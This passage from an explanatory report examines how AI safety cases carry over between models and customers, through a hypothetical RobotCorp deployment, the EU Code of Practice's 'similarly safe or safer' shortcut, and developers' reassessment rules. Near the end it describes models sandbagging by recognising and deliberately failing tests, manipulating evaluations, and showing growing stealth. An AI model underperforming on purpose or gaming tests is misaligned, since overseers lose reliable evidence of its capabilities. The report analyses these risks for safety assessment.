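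The difference in thresholds would matter even if DeepMind's argument were flawless, because the two financial limits differ by a factor of 100. A robot fault that killed 50 workers and cost $900 million would be a disaster for RobotCorp, but it would not contradict a claim that the model cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had no reason to study accidents of that size, so RobotCorp cannot lower the threshold and rely on the same evidence.

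### From deployment to a smaller decision

RobotCorp's managers first planned to use Gemini 2.5 for general purposes throughout the company. After the team found defeaters in DeepMind's case that it could not resolve, it limited the plan to a coding agent for the product development team. It also widened the system covered by the safety case to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings. If dangerous code got past one check, later checks or the robot itself might still prevent an injury.

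This gave the team an argument that could work in principle, but they had no evidence that the new controls would be effective. They therefore changed the decision again, so that RobotCorp would decide whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence, and leave the decision about deploying the agent for later. An argument can be strong enough to justify spending on research even if it is too weak to justify putting people next to a robot.

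Barrett and colleagues count this as a success for their method, which is meant to show whether decision-makers understand a safety case well enough to rely on it. The managers did avoid a deployment they could not defend, but DeepMind's case contributed little to that result. The team considered the case flawed but kept it as a minor supporting branch, and planned to remove it from a later version. Of the 18 defeaters in the team's table, 11 concerned this branch.

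The new argument also had gaps. Its top-level claim included a target of 1 in 10,000, but the team had not derived this figure or assessed how confident they were in it. If the target is a probability for each three-month period the case covers, then by the 3/n rule RobotCorp would need about 7,500 years without an incident to support it from experience alone. The team also did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity, a comparison a company would need before paying for them.

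The trial involved one imaginary company, so it can show how mismatches arise but not how often they would prevent reuse. It is also not an independent check of the external review's findings, because Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. A customer with lower stakes, such as a company that uses the model to draft advertisements, might need much less from the supplier.

### What customers would need from developers

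Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety cases with their models, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do. They ask for three things:

- Application conditions for the model, including what the customer must do to meet them.
- An analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, including how reliable it is, so that customers do not have to discover its hazards for themselves.
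- Results of capability tests in a form that customers can use to design their own controls, tied to a named configuration of the model.

The failure analysis would make a large practical difference, because whether a customer's checks are adequate depends on a failure rate that the customer does not know. Suppose RobotCorp's agent writes 10,000 code changes a year and the company's checks catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If 1 change in 10,000 is dangerous, about one dangerous change will get through every 20 years. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, about five will get through every year.

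A developer could not supply this rate as a single number, because it depends on the kind of task. An agent that writes reliable web pages may often make mistakes in code that controls a robot's joints. The developer would have to report results for each kind of task, and the customer would have to weight them by its own operational profile. RobotCorp would still need to test unusual tasks itself, but it could concentrate its testing on those.

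The choice of argument is another obstacle. An inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be ideal for customers because it would hold wherever they used the model, but developers will find such a case harder to write as models become more capable. A case that the model is safe because its aims are good would be just as convenient, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Customers therefore have to write control cases themselves. The RobotCorp trial suggests that this is hard even for a team that includes safety specialists, and most companies that build on AI models have no such specialists.

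Developers may also be reluctant to publish their models' weaknesses because attackers and competitors could exploit them. The external reviewers recommend giving trusted reviewers controlled access to sensitive evidence. A developer could not give every customer this access, but it could let one independent assessor examine the evidence and publish the conditions of use. This would work like the FAA's acceptance letters for reusable software and would have the same drawback, which is that customers are less likely to spot a missing condition.

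A component safety case applies only while the component stays the same. RobotCorp's draft case requires the company to revalidate the agent if a new version replaces Gemini 2.5, and the agent may not add code to the product until this is done. If a developer replaced the model behind an online service without warning, a customer like RobotCorp would have a safety case for a model it no longer uses.

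Some of the information customers need may already exist. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers write a Model Report for each of their most advanced models. The report covers their assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into products. It also lists foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These are close to application conditions. But the full report goes to the EU's regulator, the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

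### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also contains the clearest rule so far on reusing an AI safety assessment for another model. The European Commission published the Code in 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office can now enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

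Developers of the most advanced models must assess "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer do less of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer compares the two models separately for each risk.

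A reference model must have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The Code makes an exception for models that were on the market before it was published. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models. For another company's model, the developer would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's weights, which rivals rarely share.

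The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

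The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to get independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. It may also be able to skip the public summary of the Model Report and the regular six-month updates. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify to the AI Office its comparison of the two models.

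This resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices, but the Code protects better against a long chain of small changes. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment itself, so a model that skipped parts of it apparently cannot become a reference for the next one. Every comparison should therefore be made directly with a fully assessed model. The exception for older models gives weaker protection, much like the American rule that accepted devices sold before 1976 as predicates.

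If a reference model later proves unsafe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference for the dependent model or complete the work it skipped. The 510(k) route had no such rule at the time of the ProteGen recall. But six months is a long time for a widely used AI model, and the clause does not itself require the developer to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime.

### When a new model needs a new assessment

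A developer that cannot use this shortcut must complete a full assessment before putting a new model on the EU market, but the Code does not require it to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For example, it could reuse its analysis of how an attacker might obtain dangerous materials, but not its measurements of how much the old model would help the attacker.

An existing model may also need a new assessment if it changes. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model answers questions, and new uses. A serious incident involving the model or a similar one can also trigger a new assessment. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

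Developers' own rules leave them more discretion. Anthropic's 2024 policy tied full assessments partly to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms. Since February 2026, releasing a "significantly more capable" model has instead triggered a separate analysis between Risk Reports. For an internal model that could pose significant extra risks, the company must publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that the policy covers it.

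Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it doesn't always reflect improvements from better data or tools. A judgement about capability can include these, but under the policy, the company makes that judgement itself. Anthropic also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that developers would not need a new one for every release. This could avoid a lot of repetition, as long as the analysis describes the limits of the category.

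Google DeepMind applies one model's test results to later models for a fixed period. It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, and if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. *Gemini 2.5* describes the gap between the two levels as a built-in safety buffer. The buffer works only if capabilities do not rise by more than this amount from one test to the next.

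DeepMind expected its scheming case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but the external reviewers found nothing measurable that would show the case had expired. They were particularly concerned because developers want to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. For example, an agent is more useful if it understands its situation and can plan creatively.

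Independent review is also slow compared with these periods. The reviewers dated their paper 27 April 2026, nearly a year after the safety case appeared and well past the case's four-month limit. Many of their criticisms still apply to the method, but a customer who waited for such a review would get it after the developer had moved on to another model.

### Can a developer show that a new model is no more capable?

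A developer can often reuse a frontier model's safety case for smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others. The smaller models will usually score lower on benchmarks, and the developer can test all three in the same way. The developer still has to check how the smaller models behave, because a smaller model could be less able to help with an attack but worse at recognising a dangerous request.

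The next flagship model, however, is meant to be more capable. Under the Code, it generally cannot qualify for the shortcut if its general ability has risen substantially, even if it has become no better at biology or hacking. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that is better at planning and writing code may be able to apply its existing knowledge in new ways. The shortcut is therefore most useful for a developer's less advanced models, which cause less concern.

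Benchmark scores may also stop reliably showing which model is more capable. Suppose an older model does its best on 100 tasks and solves 40. A newer model could solve 60, but it recognises the test and deliberately fails a third of those. It also scores 40, so the developer concludes that it is no more capable than the older model, and its extra ability has made it look safer.

The Code reduces this problem by requiring developers to use testing methods that minimise deliberate underperformance by the model, even for the benchmarks in the shortcut. For example, a developer might train the model further on the tasks to bring out hidden ability. But the comparison assumes that these methods work equally well on both models. The newer model may be harder to test, and developers cannot tell from the old model's results whether the methods work as well on the new one.

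Anthropic's own assessments suggest that limits on a model's abilities are becoming harder to demonstrate. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", as it had already noted in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. To avoid relying only on those assessments, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

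According to the policy Anthropic published the same month, a developer can at first base its case that the risk of sabotage is low mainly on the model's limited abilities. As that risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need other support, such as monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive people. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. An argument that relied on an earlier model's inability could then fail for a new model, either because the new model has gained the ability or because the old tests can no longer show whether it has.

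Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that stealth and situational awareness are growing, though they think it was mainly a problem of ordinary security engineering. The incident makes it harder to assume without testing that the next model lacks these abilities, but a single incident does not show that every new model has them.

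A control case may carry over to a new model better, depending on how each control works. If separate hardware limits a robot's speed and force, and the code cannot change those limits, they protect the person beside the robot whichever model wrote the code. But a human code reviewer who caught 95% of the old model's dangerous mistakes may catch a smaller share of the new one's, because a more capable model may make rarer and subtler mistakes. RobotCorp could keep its evidence about the hardware but would have to test its reviewers again.
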